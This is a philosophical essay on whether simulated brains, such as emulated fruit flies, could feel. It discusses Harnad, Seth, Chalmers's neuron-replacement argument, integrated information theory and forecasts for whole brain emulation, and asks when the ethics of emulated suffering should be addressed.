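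Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, argues that computation is the manipulation of symbols according to their shapes, and that the symbols stand for planets or neurons only because people interpret them that way. A computer simulating the solar system has real causes and effects inside it, but they are those of computer hardware, and nothing in it orbits anything. Similarly, the equation x² + y² = r² captures the structure of a circle without being round, and a simulated heart, unlike an artificial one, pumps no blood. Harnad suggests that feeling, like heating, needs some physical property that running a program doesn't guarantee, but doesn't claim that feeling needs neurons or any particular chemistry.

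Harnad also explains why people make an exception for minds. Anyone can see that simulated planets don't move, but only the one who feels can tell whether there is any feeling.

This explains the temptation well, but it also weakens the comparison with storms. We can check that a simulated storm is dry, but nobody can check a simulated brain for feeling in the same way, so the comparison can't show which kind of property feeling is. Harnad's argument shows that feeling could be like heat, which Harnad often calls a "distinct possibility". Harnad also thinks it unlikely that computation alone produces feeling, but that is a further judgement, and it is still much weaker than the flat statement that a simulation is "just squiggles".

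In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and Seth thinks that feelings are closely tied to that function. It is also hard to separate the program from the machine in a living brain, because neurons have to keep themselves alive while they pass signals. This problem doesn't arise in a computer, whose chips last equally well whichever program they run.

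On this view, a fly may well feel because it is alive, but a program that copies its wiring keeps nothing alive. Adding hunger to the model would add a variable that rises without anything being at risk of starving. Kanai and Ma reply that Seth needs to say which role metabolism plays. If it matters because it sends the brain signals about the state of the body, a modeller can simulate those signals, but if the work of staying alive matters in itself, an ordinary computer doesn't do that work.

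The main evidence for the second option is that everything we know to be conscious is alive. But everything we know to be conscious is also made of cells and descended from other animals, so we can't tell from this which of these facts matters. Seth doesn't claim certainty either, and thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

### Is feeling more like digestion or addition?

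Simulating some activities means doing them. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 adds 2 and 3, and a simulated chess player can beat you at chess. Any system with the right organisation can add or play chess, whatever it is made of, and functionalists think the same is true of feeling.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the paper Harnad was replying to, Chalmers calls a property an *organizational invariant* if it stays as long as the pattern of causes among a system's parts stays. He agrees with Harnad that most properties aren't like this. If a surgeon gradually replaced a digestive system with metal parts that kept the same causal pattern, at some point it would stop digesting. Flying isn't an organizational invariant either, because it depends on height. Chalmers claims only that minds are different. The storm and the calculator are examples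 of the two kinds of property, so neither can show which kind feeling is.

The objection is right about some things that people call simulations. A connectome file, such as the male fly's, does nothing and is only a description. A film of a brain's activity doesn't feel anything either. Kanai and Ma accept both examples. For them, a system *simulates* a brain if an observer can interpret its states as standing for the brain's. It *realises* the brain's organisation only if it has parts of its own that affect one another as the brain's parts do, including when someone interferes with them. This also answers the complaint that a clever enough interpretation could treat a rock as running any program, because the rock's states won't change as the program requires when someone pokes it.

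A running program could do both. Calling it a simulation therefore doesn't show that it lacks feelings, and a critic has to say what organisation the program lacks. Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, anything with the same organisation has the same consciousness. They say the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions, and they don't claim that any existing computer qualifies. Seth and Harnad reject the premise about organisation, so the proof doesn't count against their views.

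Daniel Dennett thought that a complex enough model would be no different from the real thing. His disagreement with Harnad extended beyond computers to whether explaining everything a brain does would also explain feeling. Harnad thinks that one could explain it all, including every spike and spoken word, and still have left out feeling. Dennett spent much of his career denying that anything would be left out. He thought pain was a collection of things that happen in an animal: it seizes attention, disrupts plans, leaves memories and makes the animal want it to stop. On this view, any system in which all of that happened, including a simulation, would be in pain.

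Both views have awkward consequences. If feeling is something beyond everything the brain does, it is hard to see how it could make us do anything, including talk about our feelings. Harnad accepts this and says that the causal role of feeling may never be explained. Dennett has to say that whatever seems left over is a kind of illusion, which is hard to believe when you are in pain. Dennett's view doesn't readily support attributing feelings to today's fly models, though, because it requires the whole collection and the 2024 model has little of it.

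### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers tried to get past this stand-off with a thought experiment. Other philosophers had discussed versions of it before, and it remains the best-known argument that silicon could feel. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon machine with exactly your organisation, which Chalmers calls Robot, feels nothing.
2. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron would have. They replace a second neuron, then a third, and carry on until you are a copy of Robot.
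3. Each chip does its neuron's job, so you behave the same way at every stage, and would behave the same way in any situation.
4. You had feelings at the start and have none at the end. Either they vanished at a single replacement or they faded along the way.
5. If they vanished at a single replacement, swapping one neuron and its chip back and forth would switch your feelings on and off. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
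6. If they faded, there was a halfway stage. The person at that stage, whom Chalmers calls Joe, complains sincerely of a throbbing headache and has only the mildest twinge. Joe is rational and paying attention, but wrong about almost everything he feels.
7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot probably does feel.

A second version is meant to show that the copy would have the same experiences as the original. Surgeons install a silicon backup for one part of your brain and a switch to change between the two. If the backup made red things look blue, flipping the switch back and forth would make the apple on your desk seem to change colour each time. You would never notice, because the rest of your brain would carry on as before. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

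Several of the steps are open to challenge. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) asks how we would decide that a chip was functionally equivalent to a neuron. Chalmers can reply that if no such chip is possible, neither is Robot. That reply saves the principle that organisation fixes experience, but it would undermine any attempt to use the principle to support emulation.

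Mogensen tries to avoid the choice in step 4 by suggesting that conscious activity may depend on a large pattern taken as a whole, and that the boundary of consciousness may be vague. There could then be a middle stage at which it is indefinite whether anyone feels anything. Nobody at that stage would definitely have faint experiences while reporting vivid ones, as Joe is supposed to.

I think step 6 is the weakest, though.

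Searle suggested that a person partway through the replacement might know what was happening, and listen in horror as a voice they couldn't control said "I see a red object in front of me". Chalmers has a good reply, which is that the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, so nothing in the brain could carry the new, horrified thoughts.

But Joe could just be wrong about what is happening to him. Chalmers objects that no rational person in any known case is so badly mistaken, and that people who deny their own blindness, for example, have damaged judgement. Those cases, though, all involve people with ordinary neurons. The chips in Joe's head send the rest of his brain whatever signals the neurons would have sent. If someone replaced a boiler with a device that fed the same readings to the pressure gauge, the gauge's thirty years of accuracy would be no reason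 to think the new device was hot. Harnad has much the same complaint, that "you get out of a premise what you put into it". Eric Schwitzgebel, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), finds Chalmers's argument enticing but also thinks it fails.

If we reject step 6, Joe can be wrong about having a headache, even though he is as sure of his as you are of yours. Your own certainty is then less reliable than it seems. Chalmers adds that the molecules in our brains are replaced all the time. If the material matters, our experiences might be constantly changing without our noticing. An opponent can answer that the new molecules are the same kind as the old ones, whereas silicon isn't. Chalmers offers the argument as a reason to find the alternatives implausible, not as a proof, and that seems about right.

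The argument is weaker for flies. Joe's case is so strange because he has beliefs about his headache. A fly presumably has no beliefs about its feelings, so if its pain faded as chips replaced its neurons, it wouldn't be mistaken about anything. Chalmers's argument applies to flies only indirectly. If organisation determines feeling in people, whatever the material, it would be odd if it didn't in other animals. The argument also requires chips that do everything a neuron does. The identical integrate-and-fire neurons of the 2024 model do far less than that, so the argument supports concern about a faithful fly emulation much more than about the present one.

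### Integrated information theory

The most precise case against simulated feeling comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole. The quantity φ measures how much of this mutual influence would be lost by cutting the system in two at its weakest point. If some cut would lose nothing, φ is zero and the system as a whole isn't conscious. Another quantity, Φ, measures how rich the structure of causes and effects is within a system whose φ is above zero.

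*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small machines that do the same thing but, according to the theory, differ in what, if anything, they experience. Each has three on/off units and works like a tollbooth that opens after eight coins. All three go through the same cycle of eight overall states, but their units influence one another in different ways. The first machine has a Φ of 21.01 and the second has 3.64. In the third, one unit affects the other two but is not affected by them, so φ is zero and the machine splits into two smaller systems.

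A functionalist like Chalmers could accept that much. Chalmers's kind of organisation includes how each component depends on the others, and the components of the three tollbooths depend on one another differently. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) presents a harder case, comparing a simple system with a computer that simulates it. Giulio Tononi, who created IIT, and several colleagues give the details in *Only what exists can cause* (2022). The simulated system has four logic gates and forms a single whole. The computer has 117 gates and reproduces everything the four gates do, but its φ is zero. Some of its parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a little integration of their own, which would be exactly the same if the computer were simulating something else.

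Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate the neurons in a human brain without reproducing the person's experience. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch had already compared this to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. If they are right, a fly model on a laptop doesn't feel what a fly feels, and any experience the laptop does have is tiny and unrelated to flies.

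But the reason is the computer's physical layout, not the fact that it runs a simulation. Larissa Albantakis and Tononi write in *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious as we are. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the properties that matter in IIT as "neither computational nor distinctively biological".

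This may explain why Collins cited IIT in support of substrate independence. Collins's example was neuromorphic silicon, chips laid out more like networks of neurons, and under IIT some silicon can be conscious. But according to IIT's developers, the same emulated insect could feel on one machine and not on another.

There are good reasons to doubt integrated information theory (IIT). Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, objects that under IIT a large enough arrangement of very simple gates would be more conscious than a person, even if it did nothing intelligent. IIT's supporters accept such surprising results, including that a system in which nothing is happening may have rich experiences. Murray Shanahan, in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), uses the gradual replacement of neurons to argue against IIT,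 since the theory also implies that people like Joe could exist.

Kanai and Ma question the choice of units. IIT is supposed to describe a system from its own point of view, but treating a computer's gates as its basic units is an outsider's choice. Some combination of hardware variables might capture the computer's organisation better. IIT also has a rule that only one level of a system can be conscious. Without that rule, a simulated brain might have experiences at its own level, whatever the gates were doing. Kanai and Ma say the answer for simulations depends on whether the rule is true, and they don't claim to have refuted it.

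### One circuit on three machines

Even without accepting IIT, a functionalist may doubt that a brain emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness requires the right causal organisation, and a program that updates neurons one after another may not have it.

Suppose that three neurons form a loop. At each step they follow these rules:

- A fires if something has just touched the animal, or if C has just fired.
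- B fires if A has just fired.
- C fires if B has just fired, and makes a leg twitch.

One touch makes A fire at step 1, B at step 2 and C at step 3. C then sets off A again, so the spike keeps going round and the leg twitches every third step.

An engineer could build this circuit as a **physical network**, with three small devices and wires between them, all changing at the same time.

A **serial program** would store the three neurons as three cells of computer memory. At each step, a single processor uses the old values to calculate new ones for A, B and C, one at a time. It sets each new value aside and overwrites the old values only after calculating all three. If it overwrote A immediately, B would respond to the new value too soon, and a touch would make all three neurons fire in the same step.

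A **lookup table** would list every possible history of touches and, next to each, whether the leg twitches. There are 1,024 possible histories of ten steps and more than a million of twenty.

Until the table runs out, all three machines twitch at exactly the same moments. They differ when someone opens them up and keeps B from firing at step 2:

| | Physical network | Serial program | Lookup table |
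|---|---|---|---|
| What plays the part of B | A device | A memory cell | Nothing |
| How A affects B | Through a wire | The processor reads A's cell and writes to B's | It doesn't |
| Result of silencing B | The twitching never starts | The twitching never starts | There is no B to silence |

Kanai and Ma use a similar test on a circuit with two parts, A and B. A lookup table fails because it reproduces the circuit's behaviour but not its inner workings. A version with a fresh copy of each neuron for every step also fails, because no single part acts as B throughout. But they would count memory cells as real parts if the machine itself reads and writes them and changing one has the right effects. They say it is still an open question whether a whole brain emulation on an ordinary computer would pass.

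A recording of the physical network shows why the test involves interference. The right lights would flash in the right order, but interfering with the recording would not change what followed. Some philosophers find it puzzling that what would have happened under interference should affect what a machine feels during a run in which nobody interferes. Kanai and Ma answer that the parts responsible for those other outcomes are also at work in the actual run. The program reads and writes B's cell at every step, whether or not anyone interferes with it.

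The serial program passes the test of silencing B, so a functionalist who still has doubts must require something more, most obviously direct influence. In the network, A acts on B, whereas in the computer, A's cell does nothing until the processor reaches it, and the same processor does the work for every neuron. One could reasonably say that a brain is many parts acting on one another, while the computer is one active part with a lot of storage.

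It's hard to base much of an argument on this difference. Most neurons don't act on each other directly either, but release chemicals that have to cross a gap. The difference is also one of degree, since modern graphics chips update thousands of simulated neurons at once. A functionalist who relies on it would have to say how many processors a simulated fly needs before it can feel, and why.

Chalmers extends the replacement argument to this case. He imagines a tiny person doing the job of each neuron. These people gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one of them does all the work. The behaviour never changes, so if feeling faded along the way, there would again be someone like Joe, who reports a headache he barely feels. A functionalist who thinks serial programs don't feel must therefore accept that people like Joe are possible, which means giving up the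 best-known argument that silicon can feel at all.

### Human uploads and emulated flies

Each version of the objection applies to emulated people as much as to emulated flies. Anyone who expects a human upload on an ordinary computer to be conscious, as Eon does, therefore needs a different reason to dismiss an emulated fly. The model might be too crude or flies too simple for consciousness, but either claim needs its own evidence.

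Hardware could make a difference to whether an emulation feels anything. An advocate could hold that today's fly models feel nothing because they run on ordinary computers, and still hope for conscious human uploads on chips that physically copy the brain's layout. IIT would support this position, and so would the worry about serial programs. But the advocate would have to give up much of what people like about uploading. A back-up of you could be stored on any server, but it would have no experiences if someone ran it there.

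The advocate would also have to reconsider the fly once someone ran it on such chips. That could easily happen before anyone uploads a human, because a fly's brain is so much smaller. Collins mentions SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic supercomputer that has already run 80,000 integrate-and-fire neurons with 300 million synapses, more than twice the number of connections in the male fly connectome. Each of SpiNNaker's processors still simulates many neurons in turn, so it may not count as the right kind of hardware, but someone who relies on this difference should be able to say what hardware would count.

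Modellers who reject functionalism can raise the objection without these problems, since a model can be useful to them even if it feels nothing. Their position is consistent, but it depends on a disputed theory of consciousness that no measurement of a fly or a model can prove or disprove.

Those who hold that a simulated brain is only a description of one also have to accept this about human brains. A faithful emulation of someone in agony would beg for it to stop, and they would have to say that nobody was suffering. An emulated fly can't say anything, which may be one reason the objection seems so much easier to accept for flies.

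## Is the problem decades away? Evidence from forecasts and surveys

Some people would rather not argue about whether a program can feel, and say only that emulations able to suffer are decades away. They may be right, but the claim is hard to check because it could be about any of three dates:

- when someone first emulates a human
- when someone first makes a faithful emulation of any animal
- when an emulation, faithful or not, first feels anything

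Most published forecasts are about human emulations, and a few are about animal ones. Nobody seems to have forecast the first emulation that feels, although that is the only date that matters for suffering. If functionalism is true, that emulation could come long before the first human one. A fly has about half a million times fewer neurons than a person, so it should be far easier to emulate, and if flies feel, a good enough copy would too. If broad organisation is enough for feeling, the first emulation to feel might even be a model that no neuroscientist would call faithful.

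### How forecasters got their dates

The dates in the 2008 whole brain emulation roadmap only estimate when $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the calculations per second needed at each level of detail, then extended past trends in computing. For a network of spiking neurons, they got 2019 from the trend in supercomputers and 2042 from the trend in ordinary computers. For detailed electrophysiology, they got 2033 and 2068. They thought the computers of 2008 could already simulate the brain of an ant or a fruit fly in some detail, so something other than computing power was preventing anyone from emulating a fly.

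In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview for the AI research institute MIRI, Koene said that those involved mostly agreed the document wasn't really a roadmap, because it contained no concrete plan for getting to an emulation. It would therefore be a mistake to read these dates as a schedule.

In 2014 Sandberg added the other obstacles. His Monte Carlo model draws the uncertain quantities at random, works out a date, and repeats this many times. An emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is in place:

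T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The hardware date depends on the level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and the future price of computing. Serious work on scanning starts within the next 30 years and takes 10 years, give or take 10. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model starts at the same time, but how long it takes is much less certain. If in one run the hardware is ready in 2048, the scanning in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2061, the emulation arrives in 2061.

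Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In those where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and only 2.4% had it before 2040. In a fifth of the scenarios, computers never became good enough. With an older set of computing data, that share rose to 51%, though the median date in scenarios where emulation arrived moved only to 2059. Sandberg advised taking the results "with a great deal of salt" because they largely combine his own guesses.

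For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and others who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Between August and October 2024, they asked respondents for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that a worm, a mouse and a human would have been emulated. The median years for 50% confidence were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The survey used a demanding definition, under which an emulation had to copy the brain's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's.

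Only 12% of the memory researchers contacted and 7% of the others responded to the survey, 312 neuroscientists in all. The invitation mentioned only memory, though, so uploading enthusiasts had no special reason to reply. The date for human emulation is less exact than it looks, because respondents chose from a list that skipped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200.

People who work on emulation full time tend to expect it sooner. Max Schons, who led the project behind the State of Brain Emulation Report, thinks a well-validated emulation of a fly or a young fish could take three to eight years. Schons bases this estimate, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), on trends and dozens of conversations with experts. If that succeeds, a mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic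 and adds that the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50. MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate that just mapping the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

Schons also wants people to fund this work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the project's findings, says that emulations of animals with under a million neurons "could arrive within the decade". It ends with a list of projects for donors, priced from $100,000 to more than $10 billion.

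The shortest timelines come from Eon, which aims to emulate a mouse within about two years. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said in March 2026 that people would be able to move their minds to the cloud in 5 to 10 years, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). Eon was starting to raise money at the time, and investors are unlikely to fund something a century away. Wissner-Gross may still be right, but his forecast deserves less weight than one from someone without a financial interest.

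| Forecast | Smallest animals | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 roadmap (computing for detailed electrophysiology only) | Fly: already possible | 2022 to 2049 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Sandberg, 2014 (middle half of successful runs) | | | 2053 to 2080 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, survey in 2024 (10% to 90% confidence) | Worm: 2035 to 2055 | 2045 to 2095 | 2075 to 2200 |
| Schons, 2026 | Fly or fish: 2029 to 2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |
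| Eon and its co-founder, 2026 | | About 2028 | 2031 to 2036 |

Most forecasters agree that human emulation is decades away, but their dates span about 90 years. Forecasts for the smallest animals are closer together, and some fall within the next decade. People who share Eon's hopes can't set the risk aside because it is decades away, since if human uploads are at most ten years away, emulated flies and mice should be even closer.

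### Could AI bring the dates forward?

Human emulation could arrive sooner than several of these forecasts predict if AI takes over much of the research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, puts human emulation decades away if nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Human emulation might then take only a few more years.

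Emulating a human brain would take time because much of the work is physical. Researchers would have to grow neurons in the laboratory to learn how they change over time, and each batch takes one to three months to mature. They would then scan at least one mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour with that of real mice, before preparing and scanning a human brain. Schons similarly argues that AI won't speed up every step equally. Software can trace neurons faster, but it can't speed up the chemistry that preserves the tissue.

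The memo's schedule allows only two to four months for testing on mice, while the survey's median dates for emulating a mouse and a human are 60 years apart. Someone who plans to work out the ethics on emulated animals before anyone emulates a person may be counting on a long gap. With enough help from AI, that gap might be less than a year, and researchers would spend part of it making and correcting faulty mouse emulations.

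### The record of past forecasts

In a 2009 lecture, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who ran the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years. By 2019, nobody had built one that worked like a human brain. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung had already objected that Blue Brain had no clear test of success, in a book excerpt that Scientific American published as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. He wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain.

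Markram's forecast was off by only five years if we judge it just by the number of neurons simulated. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a person has, on 14,000 graphics chips. Schons reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of natural speed. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show individual cells, and gave each neuron far fewer synapses than a real one has. Because the network wasn't organised like a human brain, a functionalist has no reason to think it felt what a person feels.

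Early hopes for emulating the worm also went unmet. Schons acknowledges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that critics of the field often bring up the lack of a convincing digital worm. The latest worm models move in a few realistic ways but can't learn.

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a fish to come before one of a worm, for two reasons. A crawling worm twists so much that researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons at once. Seung also notes that its 300 or so neurons belong to about 100 types, so modellers may need a separate model for nearly every one. In larger brains, many neurons share a type, so a modeller can reuse the same rule. The lack of a good worm emulation is therefore weaker evidence about flies than it seems.

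Forecasters have also been too pessimistic, mostly about mapping brains. In 2020 the largest map of an adult fly's brain covered about 25,000 neurons. Four years later researchers had mapped the whole brain, and by 2026 they had published a map of the brain and nerve cord together, with more than six times as many neurons as the 2020 map. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the institute's part in mapping a piece of mouse cortex as "long thought impossible".

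Estimates of the time and cost of mapping a whole mouse brain have also fallen quickly. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that it would take up to 17 years, and that correcting the software's mistakes by hand would alone cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons thought brain emulation was absurd when he read the report that year. He now sees a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, partly because PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, cuts the human correction work about 80-fold. This is still a forecast, and nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price.

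Brain maps have tended to arrive sooner than people expected and working models later, so anyone who looks only at the maps will probably expect emulations too soon. But concern that emulations might feel doesn't depend on a very short timeline, because someone can run a map with crude rules long before they have a model that works properly.

### Running a model and validating it

The September 2026 demos showed how quickly this can happen. Two days after the new fly connectome came out, a graduate student working with an AI model had it running in a video game. According to Schons, ordinary gaming hardware can run as many simple neurons as a fly has, and a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000, roughly as many as six worms have.

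The network was running within two days, but that was not long enough to find out whether it worked like a fly's brain. To check, modellers need recordings of neural activity from living animals, ideally from the same individual whose brain they later map. One team has recorded 70,000 neurons in a single young zebrafish and then scanned its brain. That work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons thinks a validated emulation at this scale would need about $100 million. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the field has no standard tests to show when a model has succeeded.

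Forecasts of the first faithful animal emulation estimate when a slow and expensive process will end. Anyone with a decent computer can already run an untested model, so there will probably be a great many untested fly models before one passes a serious test. These are harmless if feeling requires a faithful copy. But if it requires only the right broad organisation, one of them could be the first to feel something, and its maker would have no way of knowing.

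How much warning people would get depends on which requirement arrives last. In 56% of Sandberg's successful scenarios, it was computing power. Emulations of smaller animals would then come first, giving society years of warning. In another 35%, the neuroscience came last. Sandberg warns that a breakthrough could then come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress had led most people to stop paying attention. By then, there might also be enough spare computing power to run huge numbers of copies from the start.

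Those figures are for human brains. Flies are already in the second situation, where computers are fast enough but modellers lack knowledge of how the neurons behave. Once somebody publishes good rules for a fly's neurons, other people will be able to simulate thousands of flies without waiting for better machines.

### When might an emulation first feel something?

None of these forecasts addresses whether emulations would feel anything. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report, Schons treats ethics as out of scope, and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents to disregard moral questions. For now, the best anyone can do is combine a view about what feeling requires with a forecast of when emulations will meet those requirements.

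| What feeling requires | First emulation that might feel | Possible date |
|---|---|---|
| A fly's broad organisation | An untested fly model with a few additions, such as learning and lasting bad states | Any time |
| A faithful copy of a fly | The first validated fly | Around 2030 for Schons; probably after 2045 for the median neuroscientist in the survey |
| A faithful copy of a mammal | The first validated mouse | 2030s for Schons; 2065 in the survey |
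| Self-awareness of a human kind | A human emulation, or something close to one | Late 2040s for Schons; 2125 in the survey |
| Being alive | None | Never |

The survey didn't ask about flies, so that entry assumes that neuroscientists would place them between the worm and the mouse. The dates are rough, and the differences between the rows are more informative. Going from the top row to the fourth moves the date by 20 years to a century, even if the technology develops at the same speed. The claim that the problem is decades away therefore rests partly on a forecast, but mostly on a view about which animals feel and how detailed an emulation must be to feel. That view has to be defended with evidence about animals and minds.

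Even the fourth row may be too late. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers are very unlikely to emulate a whole human brain without first emulating many parts of one. Some of those parts would presumably do little more than process images. Others might include the circuits for fear, and it isn't obvious that fear needs the rest of the brain to feel bad.

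The mouse is probably the hardest case for anyone who dismisses the risk as decades away, because its capacity for pain isn't seriously in doubt. The median neuroscientist in the survey gave a one in ten chance of an emulated mouse by 2045, which is 19 years away and well within the career of a student who starts work on emulation today.

### Does "far off" mean "set aside"?

If the first emulation that can suffer is 40 years away, the suffering will be just as bad for whoever feels it then as it would be now. The delay affects how urgent the problem is and what is worth doing about it today, because people will know more later and some of what they do now will turn out to be useless.

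There is a reasonable case for waiting, at least before making rules. A rule requiring ethical approval for any model with more than 100,000 neurons would cover today's fly network, which probably doesn't suffer, but miss a much smaller model built to stay in distress. A rule about particular brain chemicals would also be a guess. Bad rules would slow down a small field that could help people with brain diseases, and might lead modellers to ignore better rules later. They could even increase suffering by delaying emulations that would have replaced experiments on living animals.

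A commenter on Schons's essay at Asimov Press similarly says that emulation research will need to deal with such questions "at a certain degree of sophistication". That seems right, but somebody has to decide when the field has reached that point. Without an agreed test, each new model can look only slightly more sophisticated than the last, and none will seem like the one that should make researchers stop and consider these questions. By the time the field gets there, some researchers will also have careers and companies that depend on the answer. People who want to wait should therefore say now which additions to a model, or which test results, would end the wait.

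Other preparations are harder to postpone because the field is choosing its tools and habits now. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* proposes benchmarks for emulations and a checklist for reporting results, each for about $100,000. The checklist could include a line on whether a model has states that it acts to end, and how long they last. Adding that line would take little effort now, but much more after hundreds of laboratories have adopted the checklist. The few hundred people in the field can still agree on such things fairly easily. Carboncopies has already started on an ethics framework while it updates the old roadmap.

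Two philosophers have argued for starting early while accepting the long timelines. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, say that detailed emulations of human brains may not be feasible for decades, "if ever". They still give five reasons to think about the ethics now:

1. The field has made impressive progress that few people know about.
2. The progress will probably continue, since computers are improving and governments are paying for large brain projects.
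3. AI could speed it up.
4. Coarser emulations may come much sooner, as may other systems modelled on brains or grown from brain cells.
5. Because useful human emulations aren't imminent, nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests.

The first three are reasons to doubt the long timelines, and someone who has already allowed for them can reasonably set them aside. The fourth is more important because it applies even if human emulation takes a century, as long as something simpler could have interests of its own.

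The fifth is that distance would be a reason to start early. If the problem is far off, people can think about it before they have money at stake, but they will lose that advantage if they wait until emulations are useful. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues likewise treat the decades before human emulation as the time to understand its dangers.

For small animals, that advantage is already shrinking. Eon is raising money on the basis of an emulated fly, though it gains from any suggestion that the fly feels. A company that sold thousands of emulated mice to drug developers would have an incentive to deny that the mice feel. It would be better to decide what counts as evidence of suffering before such a company exists.

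## How the four grounds combine in the case of one simulated fly

Someone who runs a fly model could argue all at once that the model is too crude to feel, that flies probably feel nothing anyway, and that serious emulations are a long way off. It is reasonable to give several reasons, but they offer less reassurance than they seem to if they depend on the same assumption, and some are hard to reconcile with what modellers say about why their models are useful.

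### Too crude to feel but good enough for research?

One of the main reasons for emulating animals is to replace experiments on living ones. A summary of Sandberg's 2015 talk from the IEET calls a perfect emulation "the ideal lab animal" and raises the question of whether an experiment too painful for a living animal might also be too painful for its copy. A more accurate copy is more useful as a replacement, but it is also more likely to feel pain.

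How badly this clashes with the argument from crudeness depends on the experiment. The 2024 fly model doesn't need feelings to help researchers predict which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis. But if a company wanted to test painkillers on a model, an injury would have to change the model's behaviour for a long time, and the drug would have to reverse the change. On the coarse version of functionalism, that is already a large part of what pain is. If the company said its model was too crude to feel, a customer could reasonably ask why the results should apply to animals that do feel.

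The company might reply that the model copies the nerves that detect harm but not whatever produces the feeling. That could be true, and such a model would be good enough for testing a drug that numbs those nerves, but not one meant to relieve distress.

Similarly, a laboratory that claims flies feel nothing can't also say that its digital flies spare living flies from suffering, although the digital flies might still save money.

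### When two weak grounds are no better than one

Suppose someone is 70% confident that a model is too crude to feel and 70% confident that flies feel nothing. If the two grounds are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they are either both right or both wrong, that chance is 30%, the same as with one ground alone.

Key and colleagues think an animal feels nothing unless its brain is aware of its own processing, and Metzinger thinks nothing can suffer without a conscious model of itself. Someone could easily use a requirement of this kind to deny both that flies feel and that a simulated fly does. If pain turns out not to need self-awareness, both denials lose that support.

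The claim that no simulation can feel is more independent, since it doesn't depend on what flies are like or how good the model is.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. For one copy of a fly model to feel anything, three things have to be true:

- Living flies feel (F). Say the chance is 0.3.
- If they do, the same organisation would also feel when run on a computer (D). Someone who expects conscious uploads might say 0.9.
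- This particular model has that organisation (M). For a crude model, say 0.01.

The chance that the copy feels is then

P = F × D × M = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0027

Software is easy to copy, so suppose that people are running 10,000 copies.

| View | F | D | M | Chance per copy | Expected feeling flies in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads would be conscious, this model is very crude | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0027 | 27 |
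| Uploads would be conscious, the model is much better | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.081 | 810 |
| No program can feel | 0.3 | 0 | Any | 0 | 0 |

The 27 is an average of two possible outcomes. All the copies are the same model, so there is a 99.73% chance that none of them feels anything and a 0.27% chance that all 10,000 do. The figure also includes flies that can feel but don't suffer. If the flies spend their time eating virtual bananas, there may be little to worry about.

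Setting D to zero makes the risk zero, whatever the other numbers are. It also rules out a conscious human upload, because the calculation for an upload would include the same factor. An enthusiast who wants to keep D at 0.9 needs a low F or M to conclude that the risk is low.

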